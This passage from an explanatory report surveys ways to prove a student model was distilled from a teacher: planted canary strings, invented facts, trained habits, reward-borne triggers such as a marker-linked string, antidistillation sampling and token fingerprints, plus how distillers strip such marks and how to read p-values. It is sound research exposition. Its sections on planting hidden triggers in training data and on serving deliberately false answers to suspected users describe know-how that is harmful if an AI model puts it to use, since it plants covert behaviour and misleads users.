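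A visible string is easy to delete, so the researchers also tried replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. The altered word looks the same to a reader but becomes a different sequence of tokens for the model. Marking 256 documents this way produced a watermark about as strong as a random string of 20 characters. Unlike random strings, lookalikes become harder to detect when several owners use them, because the model learns to predict altered words in general.

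As the training set grew, the string made up a smaller share of the text, and the smallest model memorized it less well, but memorization barely weakened in a model with 410 million parameters. To study a much larger model, Wei and colleagues used BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and a mostly public training set of 341 billion tokens. That set happens to contain hashes, the random-looking strings that hash functions produce, which programmers had pasted into a question-and-answer site. The researchers compared BLOOM's loss on these hashes with its loss on freshly generated ones.

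They estimate that reliable detection takes about 90 occurrences, at a threshold that wrongly flags fewer than 5% of unseen strings. Length mattered a great deal. One 128-character hash stood out by ten standard deviations after only 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100. Two long hashes occurred many times but left only a weak trace because the repeats were concentrated in the same document. An owner would therefore do better to spread copies over many documents.

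Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) report a less encouraging result in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. They planted trap passages in books used to train CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. Each trap appeared between 1 and 1,000 times in a single book, and the model trained on each book twice. The table gives the AUC of their best test, which compares the model's loss on a passage with another model's loss on the same passage. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

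| Length of the trap | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Even the best of these would be hard to use in an ordinary book. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap would take up 100,000 tokens, about the length of the average book in the experiment. An AUC of 0.75 also means that an unused trap scores higher than a planted one a quarter of the time, so a single trapped book proves little. A publisher with many books could pool the results. If 100 books each carried such a trap, the planted and unused traps would typically differ by about six standard deviations.

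BLOOM's hashes were less frequent than CroissantLLM's traps. Ninety occurrences in BLOOM's training set is one per 4 billion tokens or so, while the 1,000 copies that CroissantLLM was trained on twice come to one per 1.5 billion. But BLOOM is 135 times larger, and larger models memorise more. The hashes were also more random than most of the traps, and Meeus and colleagues found that improbable passages are easier to detect. Among 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from roughly 0.65 for the most ordinary wording to 0.8 for the strangest. All copies of a trap were also in a single book, and the same arrangement weakened two of BLOOM's hashes.

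Both experiments concern authors whose documents end up in a model's first, general stage of training. A teacher's owner has one advantage over them, because fine-tuning sets are much smaller. A hundred marked answers make up 0.1% of a set of 100,000. But the owner also has to put the string in answers that paying customers read, and a recipe that ends in 80 random characters will attract complaints, then a filter. (A publisher can hide a trap in the code of a web page, where Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a web crawler picks it up and readers don't see it.)

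A more natural canary may be easier to hide and easier for a model to learn. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, studied how much fine-tuned models reveal about private training data. They had a language model write canaries at high temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely, so that the text was odd but still mostly grammatical. They report that a 12-billion-parameter model with low-rank fine-tuning learned these canaries better than random tokens and other established designs.

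Mitchell and colleagues also had the fine-tuned model write new text, trained a second model on that text, and tested the second model for the original canaries. This test detected canaries more sensitively than searching the new text directly. The setup resembles distillation, except that the canary is in the teacher's training data instead of its answers. It suggests that a canary can reach a student without the student training on it word for word. But they used 3,000 canaries to measure overall privacy risk, which is easier than making a case against one suspect model with a handful of strings.

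### Invented facts

Meeus and colleagues note that map-makers have long drawn streets that don't exist, and that dictionary editors have included fabricated names. A competitor who reproduces one of these inventions reveals the copying. The owner of a teacher model could plant a false answer in its output for the same purpose.

Suppose the owner trains the teacher to give the name of an invented architect when asked who designed a certain village bridge. The owner draws the architect's surname at random from a list of 1,000 plausible ones. The tester then asks the suspect model the same question. Whatever surname an innocent model gives, the chance that it matches the owner's draw is at most 1 in 1,000. This is a form of the rank test, and it works with closed access because the tester only has to read the answer. It can also work when the suspect model reproduces only some of the planted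 facts. If the owner plants ten, an innocent model matches two or more with a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

Getting the false answer to the distiller is harder than it was for Google, whose engineers could type the invented terms themselves and rely on the toolbar to report them. A distiller chooses its own questions, so the owner has to attach the falsehood to one the distiller is likely to ask. If that question is common, honest customers will get false information too.

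Google limited the harm to its users by choosing search terms that hardly anyone would enter, and by a safeguard that withdrew a planted page if its term became even mildly popular. A chatbot's owner could copy the safeguard, but people use chatbots for medical, legal and technical questions and may act on the answers. A teacher model that gives 10 million answers a day would misinform users a thousand times a day even if it planted a falsehood in only one of every 10,000. The owner could give the false answers only to accounts it already suspects of distillation. This would protect most customers, but it would mean deliberately misleading a paying customer on a suspicion that may be wrong.

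Invented facts can also lose their value as evidence by spreading across the web, as LyricFind said may have happened with Genius's lyrics. A distiller who filters out wrong answers, as in the TextSeal experiment, may also remove invented facts without looking for them. Such a filter would catch a false answer in mathematics or code, but probably not a false claim about an obscure architect.

### A teacher that asks questions back

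Planting a habit avoids the harm of planting a false fact, because an answer can be correct and still have an unusual form. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher the habit of ending its answers with a question about the user's purpose or situation. They used a system prompt, an instruction that the provider places before the conversation and the customer doesn't see, which requires no access to the teacher's token probabilities.

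The teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, answered the same 3,009 prompts under seven conditions. One condition had no planted habit, one required every answer to end with a question, and one required this of about 20% of answers. The students were trained from three models of about a billion parameters each: Google's Gemma, the Allen Institute's OLMo and Alibaba's Qwen. Three training runs for each combination of model and condition produced 63 students. Each student answered 561 new prompts without the system prompt, and another language model judged whether the habit was present.

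| Training answers | Teacher | Gemma | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted habit | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Question in about 20% of answers | 17.9% | 15.5% | 32.0% | 16.0% |
| Question in nearly all answers | 90.9% | 80.9% | 73.6% | 41.1% |

All three students picked up the habit of asking questions, even when only a fifth of their training answers contained it. In that case, OLMo asked questions more often than its teacher did, and Yang and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. They also tested a subtler habit by planting advisory phrases such as "In practice, this works best when" in a fifth of the answers. The students used these phrases in 7% to 12% of their own answers, four to eight times as often as students without the planted habit. This result depends more on the judging model than the first one does, and the judge's agreement with human annotators was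 only moderate after adjusting for how rarely the phrases occur.

Users did not seem to mind the habit. Twenty people talked with versions of the assistant that showed it in 20% or 50% of answers, and on average they rated these versions within about 0.2 points of the ordinary one on a five-point scale. A sample of 20 could easily miss a slight dislike.

The percentages in the first row show how often three particular small models ask such questions after training on this teacher's ordinary answers, so they are not a false-positive rate for the accusation. Suppose a suspect ends 16 of 100 answers with a question. The p-value is about 1 in 100 billion if an innocent model does so 1.7% of the time, but 4% if an innocent model does so 10% of the time. Chatbot developers have their own reasons to make a model ask questions, and Yang and colleagues deliberately used students that had not been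 trained as assistants, because an assistant might already have the habit. Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial suspect knows the right rate to compare it with.

A random draw would help here too. The owner could list 1,000 unusual habits, pick one at random to plant, and compare how strongly the suspect model shows each one. But it would be hard to find 1,000 habits that a student model can learn, users will tolerate and a tester can measure equally well.

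The students also trained only on this teacher's answers. If those answers were only a tenth of the fine-tuning data, a habit in 20% of them would appear in 2% of the whole, and the experiment doesn't cover that case. Yang and colleagues also didn't test what happens if the distiller rewrites the teacher's answers. They paraphrased the users' prompts, and the teacher then showed the habit about a third less often. A distiller who spots the closing questions can delete them with a few lines of code.

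### Habits that pass through rewards

Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the model learns from scores on its own answers instead of imitating a text. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether a planted habit can pass through those scores. In its scenario, a customer plants the mark to check on the provider, which is the reverse of the distillation case. The provider has promised not to train on documents that customers upload, and an outside auditor wants to know whether it keeps that promise.

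The auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker and adds an instruction to insert a meaningless string of capital letters, such as "ZXYPRKLMQST", whenever the marker is present. The auditor then gives slightly better ratings to answers that contain the string. A provider that trains on the documents, questions, answers and ratings together will first build a reward model, a program that predicts the ratings. The reward model learns to score answers higher if they contain the string when the marker is present, and training with it makes the chatbot somewhat more likely to produce the string in those cases. To test for this, the auditor takes new documents and compares the string's probability when they contain the marker with its probability when the marker is removed.

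Chen and colleagues simulated this with models of about 2 billion parameters. For each of two tasks, answering questions about documents and summarising meetings, they trained 50 models in keeping with the promise and 50 in breach of it, with canaries in 1% of the training examples. They set the threshold so that the test would wrongly flag at most 10% of the compliant models. The test caught 67% of the violating models for question answering and 60% for summarising. The 67% figure is uncertain, with an interval from 33% to 77%.

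The effect on each model was small. In the first task, the marker raised the probability of the string by about 8% on average, so a tester would hardly ever see the string in an answer and would need the model's token probabilities to detect it. Only about a sixth to a quarter of the reward model's preference carried over to the chatbot. The signal weakened when canaries made up 0.5% of the data and disappeared at 0.1%. When a random string was planted in the documents without ratings to reward it, detection was no better than chance (AUC 0.54).

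The test flags one innocent model in ten, which is too many for an accuser to rely on it. The experiment still matters because text watermarks do not cover cases where a developer uses the teacher only to score the student's answers. Chen and colleagues' result suggests that the teacher's owner could bias those scores instead. But they controlled 1% of the data after all filtering, and a provider's selection might remove many of the canaries before training.

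### The choice of measurement

A tester can look for a planted string by measuring the model's loss on the string's first tokens, measuring the loss on the random part alone, or asking the model to complete the text and checking whether it produces the string. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (Fan, Zhuang and Li, 2026) shows that these methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

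Researchers taught a 7-billion-parameter model 20 canaries, each a fixed introduction followed by a random code, and then fine-tuned it further on unrelated data. Their standard measurement was the average loss on the first 20 tokens, which covered the introduction but cut off the end of the code. In one case, this average barely moved, although the model failed to reproduce a canary in 7 of 60 attempts. The damage was in the last token of the code, which the average left out. In another case, the average rose noticeably while the model still reproduced every canary. About 99% of that rise came from the introduction rather than the random code.

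A third case involved 20 canaries that the model had partly learned. After further training, the loss on the first 20 tokens fell, as it would if the model had become better at recalling the canaries, but the loss on the full code rose and the model reproduced none of them. Fan and colleagues picked the three cases after seeing the results of 34 experimental conditions, and they make no claim about how common such disagreements are.

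The rank test protects against some of these errors. If every candidate string has the same introduction, a change in the model's loss on the introduction affects all of them equally and does not change the ranking. The test does not protect against a measurement that misses the informative tokens, which can hide a canary that is present. Trying several measurements and reporting the best one also weakens the evidence. With five tries, the chance that a model never trained on the planted string ranks it first at least once can be as high as 5 in 1,000, instead of 1 in 1,000. The accuser should therefore choose the measurement before testing. Fan and colleagues recommend covering the whole secret, sampling at least four answers to see whether the model reproduces it, and running the same test on decoy strings.

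### Canaries compared with watermarks

| Mark | What the accuser can show a layperson | How a distiller might remove it | Amount planted in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | The planted string ranks first among 1,000 drawn the same way | Search for strange or repeated strings | About 90 copies for BLOOM; 1,000 for a modest signal in CroissantLLM |
| Invented fact | The suspect repeats a name that the owner made up | Check answers against other sources | About 100 traps for Bing, of which seven to nine worked |
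| Habit | The suspect behaves oddly in the same way as the teacher | Delete or rewrite the telltale sentences | About 600 of 3,009 answers |
| Green-list watermark | A p-value calculated from thousands of tokens | Paraphrase the text | From 1% to 10% of 100,000 answers |

Canaries are easiest to explain when the suspect model reproduces them outright, but this also takes the most repetition in training. Fan and colleagues' model could reproduce all 20 text canaries after training on them 40 times, but none after 10 times. A model trained on a string less often may still assign it an unusually low loss, which the rank test can detect with open access to the model. The accuser then has to explain a probability, though "first out of 1,000 in a random draw" is easier to grasp than a green share of 25.4% where chance predicts 25%.

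Filtering threatens canaries more than watermarks, because a canary sits in a few identifiable places. Developers routinely delete duplicates from training data. Meeus and colleagues observe that most developers compare whole documents, which leaves repeated passages in place, but a search for repeated passages would find a canary that appears a thousand times. They report that common filters for badly formed or improbable text did not remove their canaries. But those are automatic filters for terabytes of web pages. A developer with 100,000 answers from a competitor can inspect them far more closely, and has a reason to if it expects canaries.

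Paraphrasing is more likely to remove a watermark than an invented fact. It changes the green tokens that carry the watermark, but a faithful paraphrase keeps details such as an invented architect's name. If the owner uses both methods, the distiller has to rewrite every answer and check every fact, which removes much of the saving from distillation.

Canaries are also harder to reuse. After Google published "hiybbprqag", people searched for it and wrote about it, so a search engine could later return the theatre page without having copied Google. An owner who reveals a planted string in one dispute needs a different string to test models trained later.

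## Can a teacher choose its words so that a student will carry the mark?

A plain green-list watermark gives every green token the same bonus, including tokens from which a student would learn almost nothing. Antidistillation methods instead estimate how training on each candidate token would change a student, then raise the teacher's probability of choosing tokens with the desired effect. In experiments with small models, this left a stronger trace than the plain watermark for the same loss of teacher accuracy. But the trace was still weak, and the loss of accuracy was probably larger than a commercial developer would accept.

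### Spoiling the copy

The technique began as a way to make distillation fail. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, use a stand-in, a small model that the teacher's owner runs in place of the unknown student. They also pick a task, such as solving mathematics problems, and a loss ℓ that is higher the worse the stand-in does at it. If the stand-in took one small training step on a candidate token t, its loss would change roughly in proportion to

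Δ_t = ⟨∇ℓ(θ), ∇log p(t; θ)⟩

where θ (theta) stands for the stand-in's parameters and p(t; θ) for the probability it gives to t at this point in the text. The first gradient, ∇ℓ, is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest. The second is the direction in which training on t moves them. The inner product, written with angle brackets, multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is positive when the directions broadly agree. A positive Δ_t means that training on t would make the stand-in worse at the task. The teacher's program adds λΔ_t to the token's logit, where λ (lambda) sets the strength, and then samples as usual.

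Calculating this directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Savani and colleagues avoid that by reading the inner product the other way round, since it also gives the rate at which log p(t) rises when the parameters move in the direction ∇ℓ. Before the teacher writes anything, they make a second copy of the stand-in and move its parameters a tiny distance ε (epsilon) in that direction, which makes the copy slightly worse at the task. At each position, both copies read the text once, and the formula

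Δ_t ≈ [log p(t; θ + ε∇ℓ) − log p(t; θ)] / ε

gives the values for all tokens together. The tokens to favour are those that the worsened copy finds more probable than the original does.

The antidistillation sampling experiments used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek as the teacher, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B as the stand-in, and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B as the student. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set. An owner can also make a student worse by raising the teacher's temperature, which makes its text more random, but the teacher's accuracy has to fall to 20% before the student is worse than it was before distillation. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher still gets 70% right when the student falls below its starting level.

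In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same three models. On GSM8K, the teacher's accuracy fell from 87% to 82% and the student's from 57% to 34%. On MATH, the teacher lost less than one percentage point while the student fell from 15% to 9%. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) put the student's loss at about 40% of its accuracy when the teacher loses 20% of its own.

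Accuracy scores understate the damage to the text. Savani and colleagues print a correct solution, from a setting with 82% accuracy, that contains the phrase "beverage Stingy Betty" near the end. In another, at 71% accuracy, the teacher opens by repeating the word "fiber", apologises that it can only handle requests in a programming protocol, and then solves the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests of such defences should cover fluency and usability as well as teacher accuracy. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) also considers whether a distiller could recognise the altered text, and changes only a few influential parts of each reasoning trace. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) instead rewrites the trace after the teacher has finished it. This lowered students'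 scores on a general-knowledge exam to about 10%, close to random guessing, but Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can make the traces much less useful to a reader.

### How much of the damage lasts

A distiller can undo much of the damage. Libon and colleagues markedly raised the student's accuracy by deleting repetitive passages before training, which requires no knowledge of the defence. Allouah and colleagues had the student give more weight to the answers that helped it most. This raised its accuracy on GSM8K to 52% and reduced the damage from 23 points to 5.

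*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if the distiller continues training the student with reinforcement learning, as developers of reasoning models usually do. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems. The percentages in the first column are the share of its accuracy that the teacher lost.

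| Student's training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B before RL | Qwen2.5-0.5B after RL | Llama-3.2-3B before RL | Llama-3.2-3B after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Ordinary answers | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Spoiled answers, teacher down 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Spoiled answers, teacher down 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Spoiled answers, teacher down 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

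Javaheri and colleagues take the Qwen results to show that the defence fails, since the spoiled students catch up unless the teacher is ruined too. But reinforcement learning alone took the Qwen student to 40.3%, so distillation ultimately gave it almost no benefit for the defence to remove. The Llama student did benefit from ordinary answers, and the damage from spoiled ones persisted, leaving it worse off than if it had never trained on the teacher's text. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that this may only reflect a worse teacher. In the Llama experiment, the teacher also had to lose at least 10% of its accuracy before the student suffered noticeably, and they doubt that any provider would accept that loss.

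Even where antidistillation sampling works, it deters distillation without proving that it happened. A student model may be bad at mathematics because of poor data, too little training or an incompetent developer. The method has no secret key, so there is no way to calculate how often a model not trained on the teacher's text would do just as badly.

### Marking the copy

Xu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, kept the method but changed its goal. Antidistillation fingerprinting favours tokens that would teach the student to prefer the green list. At each position, L is the total probability that the stand-in gives to green tokens, and the teacher favours tokens that would raise L if the stand-in were trained on them.

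The green list changes with every window, and so does the gradient of L, so the earlier shortcut of preparing a single worsened copy in advance no longer works. Xu and colleagues get around this with algebra. Let q_t be the stand-in's probability for token t, and let g_t be 1 if t is green and 0 if it is red.

1. Raising the logit of token i raises q_i and lowers every other probability. The effect on the green total is r_i = q_i(g_i − L), which is positive for green tokens and negative for red ones.
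2. A training step on token t pushes the logit of t up by one unit and pushes every logit, including that of t, down in proportion to its current probability.
3. In a real model, a change in the parameters that moves one logit drags others along with it. A very large matrix K describes these side effects. Xu and colleagues assume that K is proportional to the identity matrix, which means that all logits move equally easily and independently of each other.
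4. The effect of training on t is then proportional to r_t − Σ_i q_i r_i. The sum is the same whichever token t is, and adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so it drops out.

What remains is the score

score_t = q_t × (g_t − L)

and the teacher's program adds λ times this score to the logit of t. The assumption in step 3 holds exactly if training changes only the model's last layer. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many layers, so for a real student it is an approximation, and the case for it rests on the experiments.

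Suppose the text so far is "The soup tastes". The stand-in gives "good" a probability of 0.60, "salty" 0.30, "bland" 0.08 and "wonderful" 0.02. If "salty" and "wonderful" are green, L is 0.32. The score for "salty" is 0.30 × (1 − 0.32) = 0.204, and the score for "good" is 0.60 × (0 − 0.32) = −0.192. The last two rows of the table show how the teacher's own probabilities change under a plain watermark and under a fingerprint that boosts "salty" by about the same factor.

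| | good (red) | salty (green) | bland (red) | wonderful (green) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in's probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Score | −0.192 | 0.204 | −0.026 | 0.014 |
| Teacher, unmarked | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Teacher, plain watermark (δ = 2) | 11% | 62% | 6% | 21% |
| Teacher, fingerprint (λ = 10) | 2% | 88% | 6% | 4% |

The plain watermark doubles the probability of "wonderful", but the fingerprint more than halves it, even though the word is green. This is because a student learns little from a word to which it gives a low probability. If a training step raises a token's logit by 0.1, a token at 30% rises to about 32%, but a token at 2% rises only to 2.2%. The fingerprint therefore mainly raises the probability of the likely green word and lowers that of the likely red one.

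The fingerprint also leaves near-certain words almost unchanged. In the earlier example, "Obama" is red and has a 99.9% probability after "Barack". If all the alternatives are green, a plain watermark with δ = 6, a strength that Xu and colleagues use, raises their combined probability to about 29%, and the sentence would be ruined that often. A fingerprint with λ = 140, which lowers their teacher's accuracy by about the same amount, raises it to at most 0.13%, provided that the stand-in gives "Obama" the same probability as the teacher does. Where several words are plausible, the same λ practically determines the choice. In the soup example, the teacher would write "salty" every time.

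### Results on mathematics, conversation and code

Xu and colleagues compared the fingerprint with the plain watermark on three kinds of text, using the same key and test for both.

| Data | Prompts | Teacher | Stand-in | Students | Measure of the teacher's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7,473 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B | Correct answers |
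| OASST1 (conversations) | 8,192 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B | How probable the unmarked teacher finds the text |
| MBPP (short programs) | 674 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Programs that run correctly |

Half the vocabulary was green (γ = 0.5) and the watermark window was two tokens. Xu and colleagues trained the students with low-rank fine-tuning for one pass over the data, or three passes for the small set of programs. They varied the strength of each mark to compare the two methods at equal teacher quality.

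On GSM8K, at the same teacher accuracy, the p-value was 0.01 with the fingerprint and 0.09 with the plain watermark. This gap is smaller than it sounds, because under their formula, making the student's excess of green tokens about 1.4 times as large is enough to lower the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. The fingerprint also did better on OASST1 and MBPP in the unsupervised tests.

In those "unsupervised" tests, the tester didn't have the answers the student had trained on, but did have the questions, and asked the teacher them again to get fresh answers. A real case would often be harder, because the accuser would have to guess the questions too. When the tester had the actual training answers, both methods left stronger traces and the fingerprint lost some of its advantage. It did no better than the plain watermark on MBPP, or on GSM8K when the student was a different model from the stand-in.

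Xu and colleagues also measured how often each method would catch a distiller. They trained 100 students on fingerprinted GSM8K answers, 100 on plainly watermarked ones and 100 on unmarked ones. In the hardest case, with closed access, no record of the answers and a student unlike the stand-in, they set the threshold so that the test flagged none of the students trained on unmarked answers. It then caught 55% of the students trained on fingerprinted answers and 24% of those trained on watermarked ones. Having no false alarms among 100 students doesn't establish the very low rate that a serious accusation needs, because a method with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would do as well about one time in twenty. Xu and colleagues also chose the threshold using these same results, whereas an accuser would have to fix it beforehand.

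The marks that achieved these detection rates also lowered the teacher's accuracy, to 67% with the fingerprint and 66% with the watermark, from the 87% that Allouah and colleagues measured for the same teacher without a mark. If Javaheri and colleagues are right that providers would refuse to give up even a tenth of their accuracy, no provider would serve this text to ordinary customers. Xu and colleagues expect an owner to switch the fingerprint on only for requests that look like distillation. Honest customers would then avoid the loss of accuracy, unless the owner wrongly suspected them.

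For the same strength of evidence, the fingerprint harmed the student less than the watermark did, and hardly at all when the student was the same model as the stand-in. This helps the accuser, because a distiller may throw away a bad model but will release a satisfactory one, which the owner can then test.

### Why these p-values are so much larger than the radioactivity results

A p-value of 0.01 is much weaker than the values below 10⁻³⁰ that Sander and colleagues reported for the plain watermark, but the two experiments differ in so many ways that the gap is little evidence of which mark is better.

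One difference is the amount of text scored. If the student's preference stays the same, scoring ten times as many tokens lowers a p-value from 0.01 to 10⁻²⁰. Sander and colleagues scored 225,000 tokens in their open tests. Xu and colleagues count each two-token window only once in the whole test set, and answers to school mathematics problems often repeat the same phrases, so even a large collection has fewer usable positions than its length suggests. With 100,000 positions, a p-value of 0.01 would correspond to a green share of about 50.5%, where chance predicts 50%. Xu and colleagues' formula is also a deliberately cautious bound and gives p-values several times larger than an exact calculation would.

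The amount of training matters too. Xu and colleagues trained each student for one pass over 7,473 answers of up to 512 tokens each, or at most 3.8 million tokens in total. Sander and colleagues trained their students on nearly four times that much text, for about three passes, and used full fine-tuning, which leaves a stronger trace than low-rank fine-tuning. But the quantity of data can't be the whole explanation, because marking 1% of that text was enough for a p-value below 10⁻³⁰ when the testers had open access and a record of the marked text.

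Xu and colleagues set the plain watermark's strength, δ, between 5 and 7.5 in the examples they print, compared with 3 for Sander and colleagues. But Xu and colleagues used worked arithmetic, which is more predictable than the general instructions and answers that Sander and colleagues used, so the watermark had fewer chances to change the choice of words.

The fair comparison is therefore within Xu and colleagues' own experiments, where the fingerprint usually did moderately better. Nothing in those experiments suggests that the values can't fall below 0.01, and a tester with more marked answers and more text to score should get much smaller ones with the same method.

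### Dependence on the stand-in, and the cost of running it

The owner has to choose a stand-in without knowing the student. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that a mismatch weakens the fingerprint but doesn't eliminate its advantage, at least when the tester has no record of the answers. The formula helps explain why, because once step 3 has simplified K away, the score uses only the stand-in's next-token probabilities, with no gradients or information about the student's inner workings. Models trained on similar text tend to agree on which words are plausible, so a Qwen stand-in can work for a Llama student.

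However, the test covered a narrow range of model sizes. The stand-ins and students all had about 3 billion parameters, while a rival's commercial model may be a hundred times larger. In a test of antidistillation sampling, Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter stand-in with one half the size from the same family. The defence behaved much as before, although the owner would have to readjust the strength. But changing the size within one family provides little evidence about a student that is far more capable than the stand-in and assigns high probability to different words.

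Running the stand-in slows the teacher down. Allouah and colleagues found that antidistillation sampling, which runs the stand-in twice per token, took 2.9 times as long as ordinary generation on GSM8K and 3.9 times as long on MATH. Their own defence, which blends the teacher's probabilities with the stand-in's, runs it once per token and took 1.6 times as long on GSM8K and 2.3 times as long on MATH. The fingerprint also needs one pass per token, so it probably slows the teacher by about as much, though this is inferred from the similarity and not measured. The relative slowdown should be smaller for a large commercial teacher, because a stand-in of 3 billion parameters is small beside it.

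Reinforcement learning may affect the fingerprint and the spoiling differently. Rewarding correct answers directly repairs bad reasoning, but it doesn't discourage a preference between two equally good words. The mark may therefore last, though Javaheri and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their experiments can't confirm this.

### A mark tied to the teacher's neurons

A 2026 LessWrong post, *How To Catch a Distilled Model*, proposes a different kind of fingerprint. The researchers pick some neurons in the teacher, for example 32, that each fire on 1% to 50% of tokens. For each neuron, a secret key selects 256 tokens from the vocabulary and assigns each a plus or a minus. They fine-tune the teacher so that whenever a neuron fires, its plus tokens become slightly more probable and its minus tokens slightly less. A second training term penalises any other change in the teacher's behaviour.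 The method requires no stand-in and no estimate of how a student learns.

The test compares the suspect's token probabilities in contexts where the neuron fires in the original teacher with those in contexts where none of the chosen neurons do. It then checks whether the differences follow the pattern of pluses and minuses. Repeating the calculation with 1,000 random keys shows how well an arbitrary pattern would fit.

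Because this design puts the mark in the teacher's parameters, serving the model takes no extra computation. The mark also doesn't depend on exact word sequences, since a neuron may fire on a class of contexts, including many that never appeared in the training data. But the owner would have to fine-tune the teacher again to change the key, and the test needs open access to the suspect model.

The evidence so far is thin. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-1.5B, from the same family, as the student. The test succeeded when the student had learned from the teacher's full token probabilities, which commercial providers rarely reveal. When the student had learned from text alone, as most distillers must, the p-value was 0.012. It rose to 0.035 after the researchers subtracted the pattern that the unmarked teacher also shows. Neither value met their threshold for calling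 a model distilled. The p-values also assume that the scores of the random keys follow a bell curve. The researchers could have avoided this assumption by ranking the true key among the 1,000 random keys they had already scored, as Wei and colleagues do with planted strings.

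## What does a very small p-value prove?

The p-values reported for student models range from about 0.03 to below 10⁻³⁰. If the test is valid, a very small p-value is strong evidence that the suspect model's output depends on the secret key. It doesn't show how marked text reached the model, and it isn't the probability that the developer is innocent.

In an invented example of realistic size, a tester scores 225,000 tokens from a suspect model, using a watermark with γ = 0.25. The number of green tokens expected by chance is 56,250, but the tester counts 57,375, or 25.5%.

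### Two p-values from one count

The binomial test gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 2 in 100 million. The standard deviation is √(225,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), about 205 tokens, so the 1,125 extra green tokens put the count about 5.5 standard deviations above its expected value.

Xu and colleagues use a more cautious formula, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value:

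p ≤ exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Here n is the number of scored tokens and g is the observed green share. The exponent is −2 × 225,000 × 0.005² = −11.25, which gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, more than 500 times the binomial result.

Both numbers are valid, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the p-value, and 2 × 10⁻⁸ is below it. The limit is loose partly because the formula ignores γ, so it has to allow for a variance as large as a fair coin's, 0.25. The binomial test uses the actual variance, 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and this difference accounts for a factor of about 40. The remaining factor of about 13 comes from replacing the true tail of the distribution with a simpler curve that lies above it.

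The binomial test requires a yes-or-no score for every token, while Xu and colleagues' formula also works with fractions, such as the probabilities they add up when they have open access. An accuser with yes-or-no scores can still quote the formula's cautious figure to a sceptical audience. But both calculations require the scores to be independent.

### Which draws have to be independent

Words in a text aren't independent of each other ("Barack" makes "Obama" likely), but neither calculation requires them to be. In Xu and colleagues' proof, the randomness comes from the key. If the model's output doesn't depend on the key, any token it writes after a window has a 25% chance of being on that window's green list. Each new window is an independent draw because the lists are independent of each other.

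Counting the same draw several times makes the p-value wrong. Suppose each combination of window and token occurred three times among the 225,000. The tester would have only 75,000 distinct draws, and a green share of 25.5% would be only 3.2 standard deviations above chance. The correct binomial p-value would be about 8 in 10,000 instead of 2 in 100 million.

Copying can distort the p-value more than repetition can. If an innocent model copied 1,500 green tokens from marked text in its prompts and chose the other 223,500 without regard to the key, the expected count would be exactly 57,375, so copying one token in 150 would be enough to produce the whole result. Such copying caused a false alarm, with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰, when Sander and colleagues removed repeats but still scored windows from the prompt.

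Their rule against scoring such windows works if the tester can see everything the model reads. A commercial chatbot may search the web before it answers, and the pages it finds may contain the teacher's text. The tester can't exclude windows that appear on pages they never see, so they should turn search off or use an interface without it.

Even with all the rules in place, the p-values for innocent models averaged slightly below 0.5. Sander and colleagues suspect that some dependence remains between word sequences shorter than the window. Their open-access check used 24 sets of text on a single unmarked student. That is enough to show that typical p-values are about right, but not that only 1 innocent model in 100,000 would score below 10⁻⁵. Confidence in very small p-values depends on the mathematics of the random lists.

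### When the key was chosen, and how many tests were run

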